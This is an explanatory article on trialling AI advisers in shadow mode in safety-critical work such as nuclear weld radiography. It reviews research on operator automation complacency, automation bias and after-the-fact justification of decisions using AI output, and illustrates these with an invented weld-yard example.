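# Running an AI adviser in shadow mode: preventing operator complacency and after-the-fact justification

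## What a shadow-mode adviser is and how it can still affect decisions

A shadow-mode adviser is an AI system that runs on live cases alongside an established decision process, on the understanding that its results will not affect any decisions. This routine process, which may consist of people, conventional equipment or both, stays in force throughout the trial. The operator is the person who makes the routine decision, such as a weld inspector, air traffic controller, plant operator or clinician. The adviser receives the same inputs as the operator, and its results go into a log. Someone later compares the log with the operator's decisions and, where possible, with a reference result, which is the best available finding of what was true in a case, obtained without using the adviser.

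Medical researchers call the practice a silent trial, silent evaluation or silent deployment, while engineers more often call it shadow mode or parallel running. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* treats silent evaluation and shadow mode as the same stage. However, according to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of the medical literature, Tikhomirov and colleagues found in 2026 that terminology and reporting vary widely between silent trials and that healthcare has no formal guidance for them.

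"Silent deployment" and "shadow mode" are loosely used terms that can differ on whether decision-makers may see a tool's output. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, define silent deployment as running a tool in the background and logging its outputs without showing them to decision-makers. Air traffic engineers define shadow mode by what the new system can do to the traffic. A project description on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, describes control centres processing all live traffic data "without direct impact on air traffic". SESAR's *Single Remote Tower Validation Strategy*, from the European programme for modernising air traffic management, likewise requires a system that does not interfere and plays no active part, but neither document's wording bars controllers from looking at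 the screen.

Organisations run advisers this way mainly because stored data are a poor guide to live performance. Live cases reflect the actual mix of work, variation in how staff take images, and workflow. *The silent trial* (Kwong and colleagues, 2022) describes a model for detecting obstructed kidneys in infants that had done well on earlier data but at first did no better than chance in its silent trial. Before staff have to answer any alerts, a shadow run also lets organisations estimate how many the system will raise. Permission is easier to get too. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports a trial that an NHS team could run as a service evaluation, with the approval of hospital governance teams, because it left the existing workflow alone.

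### What "it does not affect the output" covers

That last advantage depends on a claim that trial plans tend to express in words such as "it does not affect the output". If this means that the adviser is not connected to the output, an engineer can verify it by checking that the adviser has no signal path to a valve or an alarm, and no permission to write to the record that releases a component for use.

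People are also part of the process, so an AI with no direct connection to the plant can still affect it. In *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)*, a 2023 report on a pilot scheme for nuclear AI, the Environment Agency and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the British nuclear safety regulator, describe an "offline" AI as a tool "with its output unable to affect the plant without human action". That description still allows the output to affect the plant through people. This happens when an inspector reads a flag and then looks harder at one weld, or reads a clearance and moves on.

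An AI system that cannot control a plant can still affect its safety through the operator's decisions. In a study for ONR, *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), the safety consultancy Adelard gives the example of diagnostic software that cannot shut anything down. An operator still interprets the output and acts on that interpretation, so Adelard asks for a very careful demonstration before anyone treats such a system as independent of the plant's safety functions. Adelard's scale of autonomy classes systems that give information or advice as "no action", but Adelard still counts the information as an input to operators' decisions and warns that omissions and bias in it can be much harder to notice than plain errors.

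In the plan for a shadow trial, then, one phrase covers two claims. The first, that no technical path exists, needs a system diagram and a test. The second, that no path runs through the staff, needs evidence about who can see the results, when they see them, and what they then do. Evidence for the first gives an assessor almost no help with the second. The adviser can also influence staff indirectly. A supervisor who has read its monthly totals may start to query one inspector's rejections. An operator who has never seen a result may check less carefully just because they know the system is running.

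### Hidden and visible stages

A shadow run can have two stages that need different safeguards. In the hidden stage, operators cannot see the adviser's results. In the NHS chest X-ray evaluation, for example, radiologists and clinicians saw none of the outputs, and the team reviewed them afterwards. In the visible stage, operators can see the results but are instructed not to rely on them.

There are good reasons to let people see the adviser's output during shadow mode. Staff who will eventually use the system need to learn what its output looks like, and designers need to hear which parts of the display confuse people. Poursoltan and colleagues also point out that silent deployment can establish a tool's local accuracy but cannot show whether people who work with it achieve better outcomes.

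Poursoltan and colleagues sort clinical AI into four configurations, from silent deployment to full automation, and the visible stage fits none of them. The operator sees the result, so the deployment is not silent. In their "human-in-the-loop" configuration, a person reviews the output and decides whether to use it, but here the operator is told not to use it. This arrangement relies on the operator to disregard a result they have already read.

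The stage also changes what the trial's numbers mean. When operators and the adviser judge separately, their rate of agreement is evidence about both. Once operators can see the results, agreement may mean only that they have started to follow the adviser. Poursoltan and colleagues raise this ambiguity for systems whose advice is used in decisions, where close agreement may reflect sensible reliance or over-reliance. It is a fairly safe inference that the same doubt applies to a shadow stage in which operators can see the results.

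### Proposed uses in British nuclear installations

A shadow trial might be a first step for work like the three nuclear industry proposals in ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (April 2026). The report covers a seven-month project in which regulators and companies discussed possible applications before anyone deployed them. All three proposals use supervised machine learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples, and keep the model unchanged after training.

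The first concerns radiographs of welds, the X-ray-like films on which inspectors look for pores, wormholes and places where the metal failed to fuse. A missed defect can lead to a leak of radioactive material. At present a person reads the films. Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company building Hinkley Point C propose using one AI component to sort films into "cleared" and "with defects", and a second to sort the defects into acceptable and actionable. ONR gives two accounts of what the radiographer would still do. In one, a qualified radiographer reviews every film with an actionable defect and only periodically looks at cleared ones. In the other, the radiographer only samples the AI's decisions. This is a large difference, because under the second account the AI could also wrongly reject a weld without anyone reading the film.

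The weld system is meant to meet the current industry standard, a 90% probability of detecting actionable defects, shown with 95% confidence. The developers train and test their models only on images of defects, so their tests can measure how many defects the system misses but not how often it would raise a false alarm on a sound weld. A shadow run on ordinary production films would provide the false-alarm rate.

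The second proposal, for sites run by Sellafield or Nuclear Restoration Services, concerns radioactive sludge. A camera films drops of sludge as they deform, and software estimates how runny the material is. An operator uses the estimate as advice on how far to fill a waste storage skip. Qualified staff make the final decision, and humans have a fuller role here than in the other two proposals. The preliminary aim is to characterise correctly at least two drops in every set of three. The developers had not yet created the training data when ONR reported.

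In the third, for the same waste sector, an AI component would identify specific items of waste by sight to help separate intermediate-level from low-level waste. Operators now do this by hand, combining careful inspection with gamma checks, and send no items to the wrong category. The AI would replace their identification step, and a gamma detector with no AI in it would then verify the radioactivity of the items picked out. The AI's detection rate is about 80%, and the developers want higher throughput with no loss of accuracy. ONR describes the gamma check as applying to items the AI has identified, so the check would catch a wrong pick more readily than a missed item.

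None of these is a shadow trial, and ONR reports no results from one. The findings come from workshop discussions. When ONR announced the report, it said that they are not a formal regulatory position and that it would review progress after a year. ONR encourages trials and early operating phases as a way to learn error rates, provided the system can fail safely. It also expects each application to be part of a defence in depth, meaning several independent layers of protection that would all have to fail before harm occurred. A human check is one of these layers only while it stays independent, so a radiographer who has begun to rely on the AI's reading no longer provides one.

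### An invented weld yard

In this invented example, a yard's inspectors read 2,000 weld radiographs a month, of which 40 show an actionable defect. The inspectors are the operators, and an AI adviser reads the same films in shadow mode. Every film has a reference result.

| | Defects found (of 40) | Defects missed | Sound welds wrongly flagged (of 1,960) | All flags or rejections | Share that are right |
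|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | 36 | 4 | 20 | 56 | 64% |
| Adviser | 36 | 4 | 98 | 134 | 27% |

Both detect 90% of the defects, roughly the rate that ONR and the Environment Agency gave in 2023 for human inspectors in a similar task. The adviser wrongly flags only 5% of sound welds, but sound welds outnumber defective ones by 49 to 1, so it flags 98 sound films and 36 defective ones. Its flags are therefore wrong nearly three times out of four. Its clearances are much more reliable, since only 4 of the 1,866 films it clears have a defect, or about one in 470.

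The inspectors and the adviser each miss 4 of the 40 defects, but these totals don't show whether they miss the same 4, and the adviser's usefulness depends on that. If they do, the adviser catches nothing that the inspectors miss, whereas if they miss 4 different defects each, together they catch all 40. The yard can find out by comparing the readings film by film, but only if the inspectors read the films without seeing the adviser's results.

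The yard will also need to accumulate defects over many months to show 90% detection with 95% confidence. Finding 36 defects out of 40 in one month isn't enough, because a system with a true detection rate of only about 79% would do as well roughly one month in twenty. While the yard gathers this evidence, its inspectors get used to having the adviser there.

### Complacency, bias and justification after the fact

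Automation complacency occurs when people check a process less because they think an automated system is monitoring it reliably. For example, an inspector at the yard who used to examine the full length of each weld begins to skim the last third, assuming the adviser would detect any problem there. Complacency could arise even while the adviser's results are hidden, because it requires only confidence in the system, not exposure to a particular result.

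Automation bias is giving an automated result more weight than the other evidence warrants. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026), a conference paper on nuclear safety review, separates two forms of it. In an error of commission, the operator follows wrong guidance despite contrary evidence. For example, the inspector sees a clean film but rejects a sound weld because the adviser flagged it. An inspector who did this with every flag would reject 98 sound welds a month, whereas the yard now rejects 20. In an error of omission, the operator fails to act because the system raised no alert. The inspector notices a faint line but lets it pass because the adviser cleared the film. This error and a complacent skim can lead to the same missed defect, and a reader of the inspection record could not tell which had occurred. They need different remedies, though, because hiding the adviser's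 result prevents automation bias on that film but may leave complacency unchanged.

Post-hoc justification means citing a result as a reason for a decision that was made without it. Suppose an inspector rejects a weld because of a dark line on the film. Two weeks later, the fabricator disputes the cost of the repair. The inspector, who has since seen the adviser's log, writes in the file that the weld was rejected because the AI system had flagged it. The system did flag the weld, and the rejection may well have been correct, but the stated reason is false. A milder form of this temptation could arise because ONR and the Environment Agency expect that operators may eventually have to justify overruling an AI system. Staff who anticipate this have a motive to record any agreement with the system. Post-hoc justification doesn't change the decisions themselves, so comparing rejection rates before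 and during the trial would not detect it.

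## How operators become less watchful when an adviser runs beside them

Besides reading films, an inspector at the weld yard has reports to write, fabricators' queries to answer and components waiting for release. Attention given to one task is taken from the others, so the inspector is always choosing, mostly without noticing, where a lapse would matter least.

In a widely used account of complacency, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments to date and concluded that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. As operators come to trust a system that performs well, they look less often at whatever it monitors and spend the time on jobs that nothing else covers. For a long while nothing goes wrong, because the system is usually right and most of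 the skipped checks would have found nothing, so the lighter checking looks adequate. The problem comes to light only when the system fails while the operator is looking elsewhere, and by then the habit may be months old.

In Parasuraman and Manzey's model, operators become more complacent after a long run without bad consequences and less complacent when they notice a failure. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and practice alone did not overcome it.

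Operators are also poor judges of how much they have stopped noticing. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies in which people's ratings of their own situation awareness correlated very poorly with objective measures of it. It also cites a survey of Tesla drivers in which 46% believed that the autopilot improved their awareness, while 45% reported that they had become more complacent. Endsley argues that the more reliable and robust the automation is, the less likely the people overseeing it are to know what they need to know when it fails. If so, an adviser good enough to adopt is also the kind most likely to make operators check less.

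### Two flight-simulator experiments from the 1990s

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored for system malfunctions. The routine missed some, and the researchers measured how many of those the participants caught. The routine's detection rate stayed constant at a high or low level for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

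After about 20 minutes, people working with a routine whose reliability stayed constant were much worse at noticing its failures than people working with one whose reliability varied. When monitoring was the only task, however, participants noticed the routine's failures very efficiently, whether its reliability was constant or variable.

Twenty minutes is a short time to form a habit, and people in a laboratory have no supervisor to answer to or product to answer for. Still, the result suggests two risk factors to look for when planning a trial: an adviser whose performance seldom varies, and operators with competing work. On this evidence, an inspector who spends a whole morning only reading films is at less risk of complacency than one who reads them between other jobs.

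Comparing two kinds of automation cannot show whether people would have missed the same failures without any automation. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested that in an experiment, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) presented the results to the avionics trade as a cause for alarm about cockpit design.

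*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. The eight flights included 100 of these events. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could miss events or give wrong directions, but that the gauges and the map were always right. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong directions for six others.

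Students with the aid made more errors of omission, missing an average of 2.44 of the six events for which it gave no prompt, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also made errors of commission. They followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong directions, and 23% followed all six, although the correct reading was on the same screen.

The scores show that the aid both helped and hurt performance. The middle row of this table is the totals minus Skitka's figures for the events that the aid handled correctly.

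| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 events on which the aid was silent or wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid did better overall, because its correct prompts helped them more than its failures hurt them. Overrating the aid does not explain their reliance on it, since on average they thought it announced 81% of events and it actually announced 94%. But students who felt that the aid let them hand off responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

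In a further experiment with 144 students, Skitka compared 48 people flying alone with 48 crews of two. The second person was told to help with the monitoring but also had multiplication problems to solve. Neither the second person, nor an instruction that participants *must* verify the aid's directions, nor the word "Verify" on the screen beside each direction made a significant difference to either kind of error. Only a briefing that explained both kinds of error had an effect. It cut errors of commission to 2.59 out of six, against 3.84 with the usual instructions, but didn't reduce errors of omission. That the plain instruction failed is a bad sign for the visible stage of a shadow run, which depends on such an instruction.

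### Experiments with AI advice

Reading weld films is more like reading mammograms, the task in a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, than like working with gauges and buttons. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, treats that study as the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms, each with a suggested grade that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

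Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. These drops overstate the harm relative to reading alone, because they include any help the correct suggestions gave. Still, they appeared after only ten correct suggestions. A trial with a stage in which operators see the adviser's suggestions could supply ten correct ones on the first morning.

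*Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025), published in *npj Digital Medicine*, compared people working with and without AI. Their AI Frontiers article, *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), describes the experiment for general readers. In the experiment, 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. They worked in four conditions: with no AI, with a predicted percentage risk of an emergency, with AI annotations on the patient's vital signs, and with both the prediction and the annotations.

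The researchers scored participants on how well their ratings separated emergencies from other cases. Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. A 100% fall means that the ratings no longer separated the two groups, and a larger fall means that participants were more worried about the stable patients than about the emergencies. The cases with the most misleading predictions included some that nurses handled easily without AI. Annotations that might have helped participants spot a bad prediction made no significant difference.

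Follow-up analyses by Morey and his co-authors suggested that participants could not reliably tell a good prediction from a bad one, and had neither slackened nor consciously handed the decision over. This fits Endsley's description of anchoring, in which people start from the system's answer and then look for reasons to agree or disagree with it. It also limits how much inattention can explain, since an inspector may examine every centimetre of a weld and still see it differently after reading "cleared".

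Letting operators choose when to consult the adviser may not protect them from its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint from August 2025, reports a randomised trial, also summarised in NEJM Clinician, of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Each worked through six fictitious cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT, running the now superseded GPT-4o model. One group received error-free suggestions, and the other received suggestions into which the researchers had inserted clinically significant mistakes. About 70% of participants looked at the suggestions, and the group given flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The model's age matters little here because the researchers planted the errors themselves. The trial is small, but it bears closely on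 a stage in which operators can see the adviser's output, because the physicians were trained and did not have to look.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports more encouraging results. It compares 236 cadets, tested in 2025 at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, drawn from a 2022 survey of nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

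In the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could check the answer by eye, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. Those percentages include trials where the advice was good. Kahn and colleagues also analysed only the trials with wrong advice, adjusting for differences such as practice scores and AI background, and estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

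Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training is a likely reason, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets also differed from the public in having chosen a military career, and they took the test three years later, when AI tools were far more common. Everyone in the study committed to an answer before seeing the advice, which may have lowered error rates in both groups. The design could not test errors of omission, which matter most when an operator leaves the monitoring to the adviser.

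Cadets and members of the public were both much more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. The two groups rejected correct suggestions at almost the same rate, in about 45% of the trials. Some operators in a shadow trial will probably ignore the adviser or resent it, so a manager who assumes that everyone is coming to rely on it will misjudge them.

Evidence is mixed on whether experience protects operators from an AI's mistakes. The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than junior ones did. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with only 20 radiology residents, training level also had a marked protective effect. But Morey and his co-authors say that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from an AI's mistake. Little evidence supports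 a trial plan that assumes senior staff are immune to these mistakes.

### Whether "complacency" is the right word

Some human-factors researchers doubt that these experiments show a failing in the operator. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed failure doesn't show whether the operator was diligent. Nobody can watch everything at once, so a sensible operator checks each instrument about as often as its record of trouble warrants, which is rarely for a reliable one. That operator will still miss some failures because they happen between checks. To demonstrate complacency, a researcher would have to work out how often the operator should have checked, then show that the operator checked less often.

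Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel made a more general complaint in 2004 when they called complacency a folk model, a familiar word that people mistake for an explanation. An investigator learns that an operator missed something, infers that the operator was complacent, and then gives complacency as the reason for the miss. No observation could count against such an explanation.

Researchers can avoid the circularity by measuring checking separately from its outcome. Parasuraman and Manzey point to studies that did this by tracking operators' eye movements or recording which readings they consulted before accepting an automated diagnosis. Researchers can then observe reduced checking whether or not the operator misses anything.

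Moray and Inagaki's point is harder to dismiss, and Skitka's scores partly support it. The students with the aid got five more events right in every 100, so relying on it helped overall. But if they had been shifting their attention to where it was more useful, their steering should have improved, and Skitka found no significant improvement. The errors of commission are also hard to defend as good sampling, because one glance at a gauge the students knew to be accurate would have shown that the aid's direction was wrong. These results suggest that some of what researchers call complacency is a reasonable use of attention and some is not, and that a count of missed events can't separate the two.

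Relying on an aid can be sensible because the aid does part of the work. In the hidden stage of shadow mode, however, the adviser does none of the operator's work, since nobody acts on its flags. Any reduction in the operator's own checking is therefore a loss, whether or not it is called complacency.

The sensible-sampling argument is stronger in the visible stage. At the weld yard, one film in 50 shows an actionable defect, compared with about one in 470 of the films the adviser has cleared. An inspector with a long queue who knew this, and who cared only about finding defects, would have good reason to spend less time on cleared films, but the trial's instructions forbid it. A supervisor who then reprimands the inspector for complacency has misunderstood what happened, because the inspector was busy and had been told to ignore good evidence on the screen.

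### How far the findings carry over to shadow mode

In all of these experiments, people were free to use the automation or advice they had. No published experiment appears to compare how carefully operators check their work with and without a shadow-mode adviser running. What follows is therefore inference, and it is stronger for the visible stage than for the hidden one.

An adviser in shadow mode might influence operators less because its results have no official standing. Kahn and colleagues tested something close to this. They described some sources of advice as extensively tested and others as "still undergoing testing", which is true of any adviser in a shadow run. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the source was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was not. For members of the public, the rates were almost the same, at 11.7% and 11.4%. These figures combine human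 and AI sources, but they suggest that labelling an adviser "on trial" could roughly halve its influence on one workforce and barely change it on another.

Skitka's study is a reason not to count on the label. The students knew that the aid made mistakes and thought it less reliable than it was, but they still followed most of its wrong directions. Doubting a system in general does not seem to make operators check the particular result in front of them.

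A further reason to expect less effect in the hidden stage is that the adviser never prompts the operator. The students in Skitka's study could leave the gauges to the aid because it would usually prompt them. Operators can't infer anything from a hidden adviser's silence or build trust from a run of correct results. An inspector would relax only if they believed that somebody reads the log and would intervene over a missed defect. That belief may be correct in some trials. If the yard has promised that an engineer will follow up any serious defect that the adviser flags and the inspector does not, the inspector has a real reason to rely on that check. If nobody opens the log until months after the components have left, nobody will catch a missed defect from it in time, though inspectors may not know that.

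Shadow mode could also strengthen the effect if operators come to think of the adviser as a second reader, because people often put in less effort when they share a task. As Skitka recounts, Harkins and Szymanski found in 1989 that people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors in spotting brief flashes on a screen as they did when working alone. An AI system may not have the same effect as those human partners, but the link Skitka found between errors and off-loaded responsibility suggests that it could.

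How duties are assigned also affects how watchful operators are. Once an organisation has adopted a system, someone is normally responsible for dealing with its mistakes. During a shadow run, the adviser's mistakes have no immediate consequences, so that job can easily go unassigned. The inspector may assume that the adviser will catch any missed problems, while the team running the adviser assumes that the inspector is still checking as before.

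In Parasuraman and Manzey's model, operators who notice the system fail go back to checking more carefully, but operators in the hidden stage never see the adviser fail. They know it only by reputation, from a supplier's presentation or a manager's enthusiasm, so its 98 false alarms a month at the weld yard don't lower their opinion of it. The models in the three nuclear proposals also stay fixed after training, so an adviser of that type may perform fairly steadily, and people in the 1993 experiment became less watchful when the system's performance was steady.

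Some loss of independent judgement is likely enough in the visible stage that a trial plan should assume it. The physicians who could choose whether to look, and the nurses whose judgement shifted without any loss of effort, were in a similar position to an inspector who reads a flag but has orders to disregard it. In the hidden stage, complacency is plausible but unproven, and it probably depends on how much other work the operators have and what they believe happens to the log.

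Even a small loss of watchfulness would matter in shadow mode, because the adviser's flags aren't used to make up for it. Suppose inspectors at the weld yard check a little less closely and their detection rate falls from 90% to 85%, so that they find 34 of the month's 40 defects instead of 36. If the yard acted on the adviser's flags, and the adviser's misses were unrelated to the inspectors', the adviser would catch about nine in ten of the additional missed defects. In shadow mode, it only logs them, and the defective welds leave the yard.

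Nobody at the yard is likely to notice that the inspectors are finding fewer defects, since chance alone moves their monthly count by about two in either direction. When the trial team compares the adviser's 36 defects with the inspectors' 34, it may well conclude that the adviser is the better reader, although the two were equally good before the inspectors relaxed.

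## How a result becomes a justification after the decision

A complacent inspector may accept defective welds, which the yard could in principle find later. Post-hoc justification changes only the recorded reasons for decisions, not the decisions themselves. Suppose the record for an accepted weld reads "No actionable defect. AI adviser also clear." At least four different sequences of events could have led to that second sentence.

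### Four acts that leave the same entry

The inspector may have hesitated over a faint line near the end of the weld, seen that the adviser had cleared the film, and relied on that to decide. This breaks the rules of a shadow trial, but the entry is honest because the adviser's clearance was one of the reasons for the decision.

The result may instead have swayed the inspector without their noticing. They read "cleared" on the screen before they had finished examining the film, and the faint line then looked like a scratch. If asked later, they would sincerely say that the adviser had made no difference. This probably happened to many of the nursing students who were shown misleading predictions while rating intensive-care patients, since their judgements shifted although they had not consciously deferred to the predictions.

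An inspector can also check a finished decision against the adviser's result. For example, they might accept a weld at ten o'clock based on the film, then open the adviser's log at noon, ready to re-examine the film if the adviser flagged the weld. This is a real check and may catch a mistake. If it does and the inspector changes the decision, they have used the result.

The remaining possibility is that the inspector cites the adviser's result but did not use it to decide. The inspector accepts the weld, signs for it, and then adds the sentence about the adviser because the logged result matches the decision. If the adviser had flagged the film, the inspector would still have accepted the weld but left out the sentence. This is post-hoc justification, and it is also selective citation because the inspector mentions the result only when it supports the decision.

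The four acts differ mainly in what would have happened if the adviser had given the opposite result. An inspector who used the clearance, or was swayed by it without noticing, might have rejected the weld. One who was checking would have looked again, and one who was only citing would have written a shorter entry. The file can't show any of this because it holds only the result the adviser actually gave. Recorded times help a little, because the result can't have shaped the decision if the inspector signed before anyone could see it. Hiding the log until the inspector signs rules out both use and unnoticed influence, but it doesn't affect what people write once the log is open.

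### Weak and strong automation bias

When a result did affect a decision, it matters what else the operator knew. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) divides automation bias into two kinds on this basis. In weak automation bias, the operator follows an automated cue, or the absence of one, without checking easily available evidence that contradicts it. In strong automation bias, the operator knows about the contrary evidence but follows the system anyway. If the adviser clears a weld film with a suspicious line in its last third, an inspector who skips that third because the film was cleared shows the weak form. An inspector who sees the line but passes it because the adviser cleared the film shows the strong form.

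Jovchevski and colleagues associate the weak form with negligence and consider it very similar to complacency. They regard the strong form as deference, in which operators treat the system as a higher authority and fail in their duty to use their own judgement. Either form can lead to errors of commission or omission.

They also count an error as automation bias only if contrary evidence was available, so an inspector who accepts a wrong clearance on a film with no visible defect has made an error but not shown automation bias. An error caused by an unreasonable workload can also fall outside the concept, which matters for an inspector with a long queue.

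Error counts alone seldom show which form occurred. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 1992 study by Mosier and others, in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots in a simulated engine fire to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three quarters of them shut it down, compared with a quarter of the pilots using a traditional checklist. Cockpit instruments contradicted the advice, but the percentages don't show how many pilots read the instruments before acting.

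Investigators reading a file after a weld has failed face the same difficulty, and post-hoc justification adds to it. If they read "AI adviser also clear" as evidence that the inspector relied on the AI, they may train the inspector not to defer to it, even though the inspector never consulted it before deciding.

### Looking for agreement

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, notice and give weight to evidence for what one already believes. An inspector who opens the log after accepting a weld is likely to read a clearance as proof that the decision was right and a flag as another false alarm. Experience will seem to support dismissing the flag. If the adviser's errors are independent of the inspectors', it flags about 101 of the welds they accept each month, and about 97 of those flags are false.

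Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for what they call selective adherence, a related habit of following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. In experiments in the Netherlands, they gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. The 605 participants in the first experiment followed the algorithm no more than the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias.

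The second experiment, with 904 participants, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. It gave the same null result, but participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after a scandal over Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefit cases, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination.

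These experiments give modest support to the idea that people pick the advice that suits them, since only one of the two tests found it. The null results on automation bias mean only that participants gave an algorithm no more weight than a human expert, so the algorithm may still have influenced them. Participants saw the prediction before deciding, so the findings concern which advice people accept rather than which advice they later quote. Still, a weld yard has its own stereotypes, and an inspector who thinks little of one fabricator may believe a flag on that firm's weld but dismiss a similar flag on another firm's. The inspector might then naturally mention only the first flag in the file.

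### Fear of blame

Legal scholars have described a more calculating motive. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) quotes a passage in which Surden imagines a judge who releases a defendant despite a high automated risk score. If the defendant commits another crime, critics can point to the precise-looking number that the judge overrode, but a judge who adopts the score "can always point to the numerical risk score as a justification".

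Some judges may already use an algorithm's recommendation as cover for their decisions. Ozer and colleagues cite research by Albright on bail decisions in Kentucky, where a lenient recommendation from an algorithm made a lenient decision about 50% more likely in marginal cases. Albright attributes this to judges expecting less of the blame for a mistake when the algorithm recommended leniency. The figure alone doesn't establish that, because judges who simply found the recommendation persuasive could produce the same increase.

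Ozer and colleagues tested whether following an algorithm's advice protects a decision-maker from blame. In their first study, 2,765 Americans read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian. The judge had decided alone or had received advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both, and had either followed the advice or rejected it. Agreeing with the algorithm did not reduce the blame. Compared with a judge who decided alone, respondents blamed a judge who agreed with the algorithm slightly more, by 9% of the scale, and a judge who overrode it by 6% more. In a second study, with 1,423 people, neither difference was statistically significant. Respondents did blame the algorithm for bad advice, but this did not reduce the blame they gave the judge.

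Medical experiments give operators another reason to want the AI's advice to support their decisions. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 2,808 people, including 248 German physicians, to judge a doctor whose cancer patient had been harmed. The doctor had accepted or rejected an AI recommendation for either a standard or a non-standard dose of chemotherapy. Participants thought it less reasonable to reject advice that matched standard care than to accept it, but made no such distinction when the advice was non-standard.

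American lay participants rated a non-standard dose 5.16 out of 7 for reasonableness when the AI had recommended it, and 4.74 when the doctor had gone against the AI's advice to give it. The treatment and the harm were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the AI's recommendation. The German physicians drew a similar distinction, but German lay participants did not.

Disagreeing with an AI can look even worse when the AI turns out to be right. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment led by Michael Bernstein with more than 1,300 participants. The results suggest that people find radiologists more culpable for missing an abnormality if an AI system detected it. In a later experiment by Bernstein's team, 282 mock jurors considered a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly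 75% faulted the radiologist who read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* quotes a co-author, Grayson Baird, who says that the serious consequences of disagreeing with AI give radiologists an incentive not to disagree.

Unlike the people in these scenarios, an inspector in a shadow trial is not allowed to use the advice. That should protect the inspector, but the log still contains the adviser's assessment of every weld. If one of the 101 accepted welds that the adviser flagged fails in service, somebody will probably find the flag and may hold it against an inspector who never saw it. Worry about such outcomes is common in radiology. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey in which fear of a lawsuit affected over 52% of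 breast-imaging specialists. For someone with that fear, recording the adviser's agreement is an easy precaution, even if the judge experiments suggest that it may not work.

### Having to explain disagreement

An organisation can add to the pressure by asking operators to justify only one choice, such as overruling the AI. Participants in workshops that ONR and the Environment Agency ran in 2023 wanted users to start with "a spirit of distrust" and challenge the AI where appropriate. They expected that operators would at first have to explain why they followed the AI, but may eventually have to explain why they overruled it instead. Participants called this a difficult area because people tend to trust technology.

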